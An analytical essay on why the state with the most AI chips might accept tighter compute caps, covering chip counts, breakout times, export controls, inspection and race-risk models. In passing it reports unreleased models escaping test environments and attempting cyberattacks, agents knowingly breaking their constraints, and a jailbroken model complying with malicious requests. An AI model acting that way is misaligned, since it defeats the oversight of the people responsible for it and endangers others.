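# Why a state with the most AI chips might accept tighter limits than its rivals

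## What would it mean for the leader to accept a tighter cap?

Training and running a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and specialised chips provide nearly all of it. A state's compute is mostly its stock of these chips. Governments that wanted to limit AI development by treaty would probably start with the chips, because they are physical objects that an inspector can in principle count. Ideas and software are harder to track because they copy easily and leave few traces. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field.

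Such a treaty would set caps, which are agreed upper limits either on the chips a party holds or on the computing power anyone may use for a given purpose, such as training one model. The United States has by far the largest stock of chips, which makes it the leader in any such bargain. China, a distant second, is the main rival. An asymmetric cap requires one party to give up more than the other. Whether a leader could have good reasons to accept one depends on how large its lead is and what it would be giving up more of.

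### The unit of account

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Researchers therefore convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same computing power. The usual conversion comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

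The H100-equivalent would be a flawed unit for a treaty because it measures theoretical arithmetic speed and ignores memory, which often determines how fast a trained model can answer users. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules for China, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100. Yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed estimate of the Chinese stock, rates it as arguably better than the H100 for inference, the work of running a trained model. A party could fill a quota set in H100-equivalents with such chips and have far more useful capacity than the quota suggests. The gap between the measures is also growing, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times.

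Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's figure is 17.1 million. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be near 50 million by the end of 2026, though that is an extrapolation. In most of Epoch AI's error ranges for chip sales, the high end is about twice the low end.

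### Who has the chips

The meaning of a tighter cap depends on whether it counts the chips located in the leading state, the chips its firms own, or the chips its firms can use.

The newest figures on where AI compute is located date from October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with data on domestic production, and estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, with roughly 18% elsewhere. Epoch AI's May 2025 figures, which still circulate, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. Those shares came from a survey of large computing clusters that covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may therefore reflect the change of method as much as a real decline. The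 Chinese share is also less certain than the American one, because customs records are least reliable where smuggling is most common.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. This is close to the 72% figure only by coincidence, because it counts the five companies' chips in any country and leaves out other American owners. The full American share by ownership must therefore be higher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the AI developer renting them, and its Chinese total omits smuggled chips.

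A treaty's drafters would need to decide whether to cap chips by location or by ownership. A cap on chips located in the United States would leave an American company free to build data centers in Malaysia or the Gulf. If the cap instead covered chips owned by American companies, inspectors would need access to sites in countries that might not have signed the treaty.

Use is the hardest to pin down. ChinaTalk puts the compute that Chinese firms have access to at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate has four parts:

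| Route | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A companion estimate, based on what it takes to train and serve China's models, gave nearly the same total. Excluding rented chips, it puts about 1.8 million on Chinese soil, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide, close to the 10% from customs data. Including them raises China's share to about 14%. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's compute.

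The American lead depends partly on American policy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China would fall further behind if it relied on its own factories. But the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That would roughly double the computing power available to Chinese firms, based on ChinaTalk's total. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025.

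### Four senses of "tighter"

Suppose the leader holds 10 million H100-equivalents and the rival 1 million. The real ratio between the chips located in each country is nearer seven to one, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier. Here are some rules the two might agree on.

| Rule | Leader gives up | Leader keeps | Rival gives up | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut by half | 5 million (50%) | 5 million | 0.5 million (50%) | 0.5 million |
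| Leader cuts 80%, rival 50% | 8 million (80%) | 2 million | 0.5 million (50%) | 0.5 million |
| Same ceiling of 1 million for both | 9 million (90%) | 1 million | nothing | 1 million |
| Ceiling of 0.8 million for the leader, 1 million for the rival | 9.2 million (92%) | 0.8 million | nothing | 1 million |

Every row is tighter for the leader in some sense, but the deals are very different. If both sides halve their stocks, the leader scraps ten times as many chips as its rival and still has ten times as many left. The leader can also give up a larger percentage, 80% against 50%, and keep a lead of four to one. The last row is the only one where the leader accepts a lower final ceiling than its rival and so falls behind. People who argue about whether the United States should "accept deeper cuts" can easily be talking about different rows.

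A party can also accept more intrusive inspection, which the table does not show. Verification covers the inspections, records and technical measures that parties use to check that others comply. One such measure is location verification, a group of methods for establishing where a chip physically is. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, discusses it as a tool for enforcing export controls, but treaty inspectors would also need to know where chips are. A treaty could deliberately place a heavier burden on the leader, for instance by letting foreign inspectors examine what the leader's chips were computing but only count the rival's. Even identical rules would burden the leader more, because it has more to inspect. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

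The row with the same ceiling for both countries would require very unequal cuts. With the real shares, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, a common ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up 86% of the compute on its soil while China gave up none. At half China's level, the cuts would be 93% and 50%. Whatever fraction of its stock China kept, the United States would keep about a seventh of that fraction. An American senator could fairly describe such a treaty as unilateral disarmament because of the cuts, though a Chinese negotiator could just as fairly describe it as parity because the ceiling is the same for both.

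The size of the cut depends on how many chips China has, which is uncertain. If the United States has 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it has 14.4 million. To match China, it would have to cut that stock by about 88% using the low end of ChinaTalk's estimate for China, or about 67% using the high end.

### Breakout time

Even if both sides had promised not to develop a forbidden capability, a rival would care about the leader's final level because the promise might not hold. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability. Detection time is the time others need to discover the violation after it starts. Together they largely determine the response window, which is the time a state has to discover and answer a rival's violation before the violation becomes decisive.

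If the forbidden capability is a model that takes a known amount of computing to train, breakout time follows from a simple division:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations the training run requires, $N$ the number of chips, $s$ the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and $u$ the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice.

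As an illustration, suppose that the treaty forbids any training run of $10^{28}$ operations and that utilisation is 40%. An H100 performs about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A leader with 10 million H100-equivalents would then finish the forbidden run in about 29 days. A rival with 1 million would need about 293. (In 8-bit arithmetic the chips run twice as fast, which would halve both numbers and leave the ratio alone.)

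Since everything else in the formula is the same for both sides, equal breakout times require equal stocks. The leader would have to cut its stock by 90% to match the rival's breakout time of 293 days, while the rival would cut nothing. If both sides instead halved their stocks, the leader's breakout time would be 59 days and the rival's 585. The rival would have scrapped half its chips and would still face an opponent able to break out ten times faster.

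Safety may not require exact equality, though. Each side needs enough time to notice a violation and respond. Suppose inspectors would take 60 days to discover a forbidden run and governments another 90 to act. Without a cut, the leader could finish the run in 29 days, about a month before inspectors discovered it. The run must instead take at least 150 days, which allows a ceiling of about 2 million H100-equivalents. The leader would cut its chips by 80% and still have twice as many as its rival, which would already be under the ceiling and have room to grow.

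The leader could also accept more intrusive inspection in exchange for a higher chip ceiling. In this example, if inspection cut detection time from 60 days to 10, a run of 100 days would be slow enough, and the ceiling could rise by almost a million H100-equivalents, to about 2.9 million. This trade could suit a leader that would rather open its data centres to inspectors, and risk exposing secrets, than give up chips.

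### What the formula leaves out

The number $C$ falls as better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations. If a new method needed only a tenth as many, 1 million chips could produce the forbidden capability in 29 days, the same time the uncapped leader needed before. A fixed cap therefore loosens over time unless the parties keep lowering it or somehow restrain the research as well. The formula also counts every operation equally, whoever designs the run, but a strong research team gets more out of the same chips, and no treaty limit on hardware would remove that advantage.

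Hidden chips affect $N$. Existing smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape a government that is looking for them. Epoch AI made two estimates, one from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from evidence of resale inside China, and the results overlapped substantially. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Beijing could declare those chips if it signed a treaty. But if a party that declared 1 million H100-equivalents hid another 660,000, its breakout time would drop from 293 days to about 176, and with 1.6 million hidden it would drop to about 113. Hiding 660,000 would shorten the breakout time of a leader with 10 million chips by less than two days. Hidden chips matter more when caps are lower, so deeper cuts need better inspection.

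Counting chips is hard even for a seller with its own sales records. Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer, at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 or more Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later reported that it had located "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

The example also assumes that a state can use all its chips for one run, which no state does today. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading American developers, together had under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even pooled, these would have taken more than 73 days to complete the run. A single site would take longer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity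 of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies nearly 1.2 million at Colossus 2, which could complete the forbidden run in about 250 days, while Horinger would need almost ten years.

These limits are changing fast. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In an emergency, a government could also order its companies to pool their chips, though linking many sites into one run would be somewhat less efficient. It is less clear whether China could count on the million or so H100-equivalents that its firms rent abroad. The likelier obstacle is that the host country, or the American company that owns the machines, could switch them off. ChinaTalk doubts that these chips are much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over such distances, but that reason seems weak, since the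 delay that slows training is between chips in the same cluster, which sit side by side.

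## What would verified limits on rivals give the leader that its lead does not?

A lead in chips doesn't stop a rival from making more, and the leader still has to guess how many chips the rival has and what it uses them for. A verified treaty could limit the rival's production and let the leader check both. In return, the leader would give up some of its own chips. How many it should give up depends on the smallest concession the rival would accept, and on how much the leader could achieve without a treaty by refusing to export chips.

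### Why a rival might refuse equal cuts

Equal percentage cuts look like the natural opening offer. In the earlier example of 10 million H100-equivalents against 1 million, they would preserve the leader's tenfold advantage, and a cap on new chips would keep it tenfold for as long as the treaty lasted. A rival that expects to catch up even partly without a treaty would give up that prospect by signing, so it would sign only if it greatly feared an uncontrolled race.

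In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to slow its development of the most advanced models, or "pacing", if the deal puts it permanently in second place. Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. The obvious way to throttle China's AI industry is to cut off its supply of foreign chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing. Under the deal, the United States would hold back from throttling, and both countries would slow down. Goldstein and Salib were writing in October 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for pacing. Several unreleased models had also recently escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Their earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not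 a Race* (2025), had already argued that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress, and the 2026 paper adds throttling as a way to pressure China into it.

Chinese reactions to the calls for pacing support their premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the industry to slow down in an essay that also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay. *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力 背后是资本、安全与竞争的三重博弈* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compared the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side plotted to kill the guest. In the commentary's account, China could join a slowdown that protected the American lead or be blamed for refusing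 to make AI safe. Its strongest suspicions concerned verification, because American industry standards for testing models and monitoring compute could become the international rules. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "Development is paramount".

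Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, met the same suspicion in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recalls telling a counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

But none of these people was responding to an offer of parity. The September proposal combined a slowdown with tighter export controls, so the reaction to it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to deeper American cuts. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, holds that China strongly prefers arms control on AI, because it is behind and because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. This can be reconciled with the refusals, since a state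 in second place has reason to want a treaty that slows the leader but to reject one that would keep it in second place.

The concessions China would want in return for signing also depend on its goals for AI. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. If so, Beijing would give up relatively little by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, and it might settle for smaller concessions. The cap would also be less useful to Washington, because it would prevent something Beijing had not planned to do.

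### Threats and concessions

The leader can make signing more attractive by offering to cut more of its own chips, or make refusal less attractive by threatening to hold the rival back. To see roughly how the two relate, suppose the rival cares only about the ratio between the two chip stocks, and will sign any treaty that gives it at least as good a ratio as it expects by 2030 without a treaty.

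Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, gives plausible projections of the ratio between compute installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms. Under a loose, transactional policy, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Under strict enforcement, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it rises to 17 to 1 if Chinese production disappoints, but falls to 5 to 1 if production does well.

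If the rival keeps its 1 million H100-equivalents, these forecasts imply the following prices:

| American controls | Chinese chip production | Ratio expected by 2030 | Leader's ceiling | Leader's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Strong | 3 to 1 | 3 million | 70% |
| Loose | Weak | 5 to 1 | 5 million | 50% |
| Strict | Strong | 5 to 1 | 5 million | 50% |
| Strict | Weak | 17 to 1 | 10 million | none |

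On these numbers, a believable threat to tighten controls would save the leader 2 million H100-equivalents if China's factories do well and 5 million if they do badly. The calculation is crude because a rival that also feared accidents would accept less, and one that refused second place on any terms would demand more. If Goldstein and Salib are right that permanence is the obstacle, even a 3-to-1 ratio might fail unless the ceilings converged over time.

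The leader loses chips when a concession succeeds but loses nothing when a threat does. If the rival doesn't give in to the threat, though, the leader must either back down or carry it out, which means losing sales, inviting retaliation and giving the rival another reason to build its own industry. The threat must also be conditional, because Beijing gains nothing by signing if Washington is going to tighten controls anyway.

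It is hard to keep export controls as permanent policy and also use them as a bargaining chip. Beall credits American pressure with making Chinese officials willing to talk. They complained to him first about export controls, then about limits on remote access to compute and about blacklisted companies. He thinks a 2024 dialogue in Geneva failed because Washington had no such leverage. But he would tighten the controls regardless and cooperate only on a narrow set of dangers, chiefly weaponised AI and AI that escapes control. That approach may be enough for the modest deal he wants, which is a sentence in a joint statement and a designated official on each side. China would probably expect Washington to relax some of its restrictions in return for a ceiling on Chinese chips.

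### Is the lead growing or shrinking?

Estimates of the American lead in models are vague. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes it as "at least several months". The lead in chips is far larger. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China.

The gap in new production is wider still. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s, one of Nvidia's newer chips, while Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2% of American output. Anthropic cites a comparison of company plans in which Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

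China is only months behind partly because its developers use American chips, many of them smuggled or rented abroad. Anthropic's paper mentions a case in which federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese companies could legally rent such chips because American law governed their sale but not remote access to them.

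Distillation is a different kind of leak. A developer opens accounts with an American company, often thousands under false names, sends the company's model a great many questions, and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities independently, though Anthropic notes that the copier still needs a minimum amount. American firms also sell training data directly to Chinese developers, according to Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*. A treaty that only counted chips would not restrict either practice.

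Verified limits on a rival's chips would give the leader some protection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two AI powers in which diffusion, the flow of the leader's methods to the follower, fades as the follower closes in. A follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. In this model, keeping the rival's chip stock small gains the leader more than seven months.

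Whether Washington should seek a deal now or later depends on whether its lead in compute is growing or shrinking. In three of Rhodium Group's four forecasts, the American advantage is smaller in 2030 than in 2027. If Washington believes one of those three, it should bargain while it is strongest, because a rival close to parity has less to fear from throttling and less to gain from American restraint. In the fourth forecast, which combines strict controls with weak Chinese production, the lead keeps growing. If Washington expects that outcome, it can wait, and by the calculation above the rival will demand less in return for a deal.

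A rival that expects to catch up has reason to stall, so a leader whose advantage is shrinking may have to offer more just when it most wants a deal. The two sides could still agree if each feared that its own position would worsen, or if both were sufficiently afraid of the race itself. Even after signing, the rival could demand better terms once it had grown stronger. A ceiling on the rival's chip production is the leader's best protection against that, since it limits the growth that would increase the rival's bargaining power.

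These calculations assume gradual change, but AI might make change sudden. Rhodium Group thinks the main question is whether AI that builds its successors without human help would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or only a gradual advantage. A leader that expected a decisive lead might prefer to keep building AI rather than sign an agreement. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a rival might start a preventive war if it expected to end up at the mercy of a leader whose lead was growing, and that such a war would be extremely damaging to the United States. The paper therefore argues that restraint benefits the United States and is not an undue concession.

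### The case for relying on export controls

A supporter of export controls would say that a treaty makes the leader accept limits to get something it already has. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, without reducing its own stock of chips. If anything, the chips that China cannot buy are available to American companies. The Biden administration said it aimed to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

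Anthropic's paper makes this case with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened the controls, cracked down on smuggling and overseas data centres, and deterred distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them for repression and cyberattacks, and sells cheap, good-enough systems around the world. By one estimate in the paper, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions.

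Anthropic expects a lead in chips to compound. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, which lead to better training methods, and better models then help build their successors. Anthropic therefore doubts that a shortage of chips will make Chinese developers inventive enough to close the gap. It also argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. On this view, Washington should secure the lead first and bargain afterwards, if at all.

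There is good evidence that the controls matter. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers name the shortage of compute as a main constraint and blame the controls for it. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former White House technology official, argues that the controls should be judged against a China that had the chips as well as the talent and energy, in which case the race would be "much tighter". China's recent successes, which critics of the controls often cite, are weak evidence of how far it would have got with unrestricted supplies.

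The promised lead of 12 to 24 months is harder to assess. Anthropic does not show how a ratio of chips translates into months of lead, and it has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. A large lead would still be valuable, because the leader could use some of it to be cautious without any treaty. With an 18-month lead, it could delay a dangerous model for a year and still be ahead.

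A lead could not stop the rival from reaching the same point later. In the favourable scenario in Anthropic's paper, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, under whatever safeguards Beijing chooses. The paper gives reasons to worry about those safeguards. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and when a common technique for evading safeguards was used, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A lead is therefore good protection against Chinese superiority, but poor protection against a dangerous model that arrives in China 18 months after its American equivalent.

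Amodei's later position falls between the two. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he sees the perceived need to stay ahead of China as a limit on how far democracies can slow down, and that he considers higher forms of global agreement unlikely. Rhodium Group describes the resulting argument that the United States can slow its own development only if China slows too, and that tighter controls are the way to slow China. This approach does not require China to sign an agreement, but it does require the controls to remain effective.

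US export controls have not been stable so far. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculated that the new rule could allow as many as 2 million sales, although deliveries have been far smaller. In May the department reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a requirement that dates from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. In November it finally restricted the rental of American compute in overseas data centres. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that Nvidia had audited, after reports that officials had stalled the listing for months.

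Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* calls this approach to technology policy "erratic" and "deal-driven". Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between its loose and strict scenarios. A future president could abandon a treaty too, but until then the treaty would bind China, whereas a unilateral control binds only those who trade with the United States.

Export controls also cannot cap how much China makes for itself. They can slow its factories by depriving them of equipment, but by an uncertain amount. In Rhodium Group's forecasts, strict controls combined with strong Chinese production give the same 5 to 1 ratio in 2030 as loose controls with weak production. How well China's factories perform matters as much as American policy, and only an agreement that covered those factories could cap their output.

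### What inspectors could find

Washington knows little about China's AI chip output. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration estimated Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. This uncertainty also complicates export policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing chip sales only while the United States has at least ten times as much compute as China. Nobody could apply that rule accurately without a count of China's chips, and the effects of an error would last for years because the chips stay in use that long.

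Inspection could give the leader a count of its rival's chips and, more importantly, some knowledge of what they were running, neither of which export controls provide. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for instance, proposes a pause in which both sides declare their compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that such a pact would not require trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that limits bind the other too. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. NIPP's prediction that China would cheat is a serious objection to a treaty without inspections, but how serious it is for a treaty with them depends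 on how much China could hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: watching the chips in declared sites, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible. An inspector with access to a site can use cameras and power measurements, rerun a sample of the declared work or, as a last resort, have the machines switched off. New chips can be tracked because very few companies can make them, and a secret factory for advanced AI chips is not feasible today. If tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins.

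That search is the weak point. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced worldwide to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million with no known owner. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and an installation of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

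The 10,000 figure is based on a single open-source analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A state could also spread a larger stock over many small sites, with some loss of efficiency.

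The United States can use satellites to look for large sites without a treaty. A treaty would add declarations to check against the images, access to electricity and sales records, and the right to enter suspicious buildings. It might also protect whistleblowers, but an American negotiator would be unwise to count on many in China.

How much a hidden stock matters depends on what the treaty forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey ban training runs above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, all lower than the $10^{28}$ in the breakout example earlier. With the same chip speed and 40% utilisation, a hidden stock could reach the limits in these times:

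| Hidden H100-equivalents | $10^{24}$ operations | $10^{25}$ | $10^{27}$ | $10^{28}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days | 293 days |

Inspection would therefore work well for a treaty that banned only the largest runs. A site small enough to escape the satellites would need years to break such a treaty, but only a few days to break one with a limit of $10^{24}$. Better training methods will lower the necessary limit, so the leader would gain the most from accepting limits on its chips early. Inspectors could then find and register the rival's chips while violations still required sites large enough to see.

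## How much is a slower race worth to the state in front?

The state leading an AI race can lose by racing even if no rival overtakes it. Rushing makes it more likely to build an AI it cannot control, and a rival that expects to lose may sabotage its projects or attack it. How much a slower race is worth to the leader therefore depends on how likely it thinks these losses are and how badly it wants to win.

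### Haste and the size of the lead

Race pressure is the push to develop faster and with less caution because a rival might get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this pressure is especially dangerous on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, because an unsafe system is quicker and easier to build than a safe one. A race leaves less time, money and staff for safety research and makes it harder for the two sides to cooperate on it. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, have given governments real cases to worry about.

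*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of race pressure that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

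A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the top team is ahead of the second by $\Delta$. If the top team chooses safety $s$, the second can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about $s - \Delta$. If it stays behind instead, the top team succeeds with probability $s$, which is worth $s(1 - e)$ to the second team. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

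$$s - \Delta = s(1 - e), \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The top team's safety level can therefore be as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to complete safety. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 wins but runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 lowers the risk to 20%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likelier to be close together. If $\mu$ is 1, so that dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the whole range of ability, the average risk at full enmity is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. At half the enmity, it is 42% and 67%. (These are not forecasts. They follow from the assumption that a unit of safety costs exactly a unit of speed.)

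Knowing the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's face a 50% risk at full enmity, instead of 67%. Inspectors could therefore make the race more dangerous if they revealed how close the rival was without limiting what either side did next.

The formula complicates the case for the leader giving up part of its advantage, because if the race continues, cutting the lead from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 70%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build up a lead and later "cash in" part of it on safety. Rendall and colleagues respond that this plan assumes both that China would not start a preventive war first and that Washington would actually use the lead to improve safety.

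A binding agreement changes the calculation, because the teams no longer choose their own safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements without estimating their value, but their model allows a rough estimate. Suppose a treaty makes both teams build with complete safety and gives them an even chance of finishing first. The leader then expects $1 - e/2$, whereas the race is worth $\Delta/e$ to it. At full enmity ($e = 1$), a leader 0.3 ahead gets 0.5 from the treaty and 0.3 from the race, so it should accept the treaty even though that means giving up its whole lead. A leader 0.8 ahead gets 0.8 from the race and should refuse.

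On this model, deep cuts suit a leader with a modest lead, and only if they also restrain the rival. It is hard to say whether the United States' lead is modest, because it has about seven times as much compute on its soil as China but its models are only months ahead.

### A rival that expects to lose

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a superpower would threaten to wreck a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

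The threatened attacks escalate in steps. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, move on to overt cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. If each side knows that the other can ruin such a project, neither has much to gain by starting one.

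In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think states could carry out these threats now. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on attacking before the harm rather than retaliating after it, and the victim doesn't have to know who attacked.

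*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, compares MAIM with the usual conditions for successful deterrence. Its first objection is that there may be no obvious moment to strike, because AI takes over research gradually. Once AI is improving itself, progress might also be too fast for anyone to react. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next models will do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also express doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's progress.

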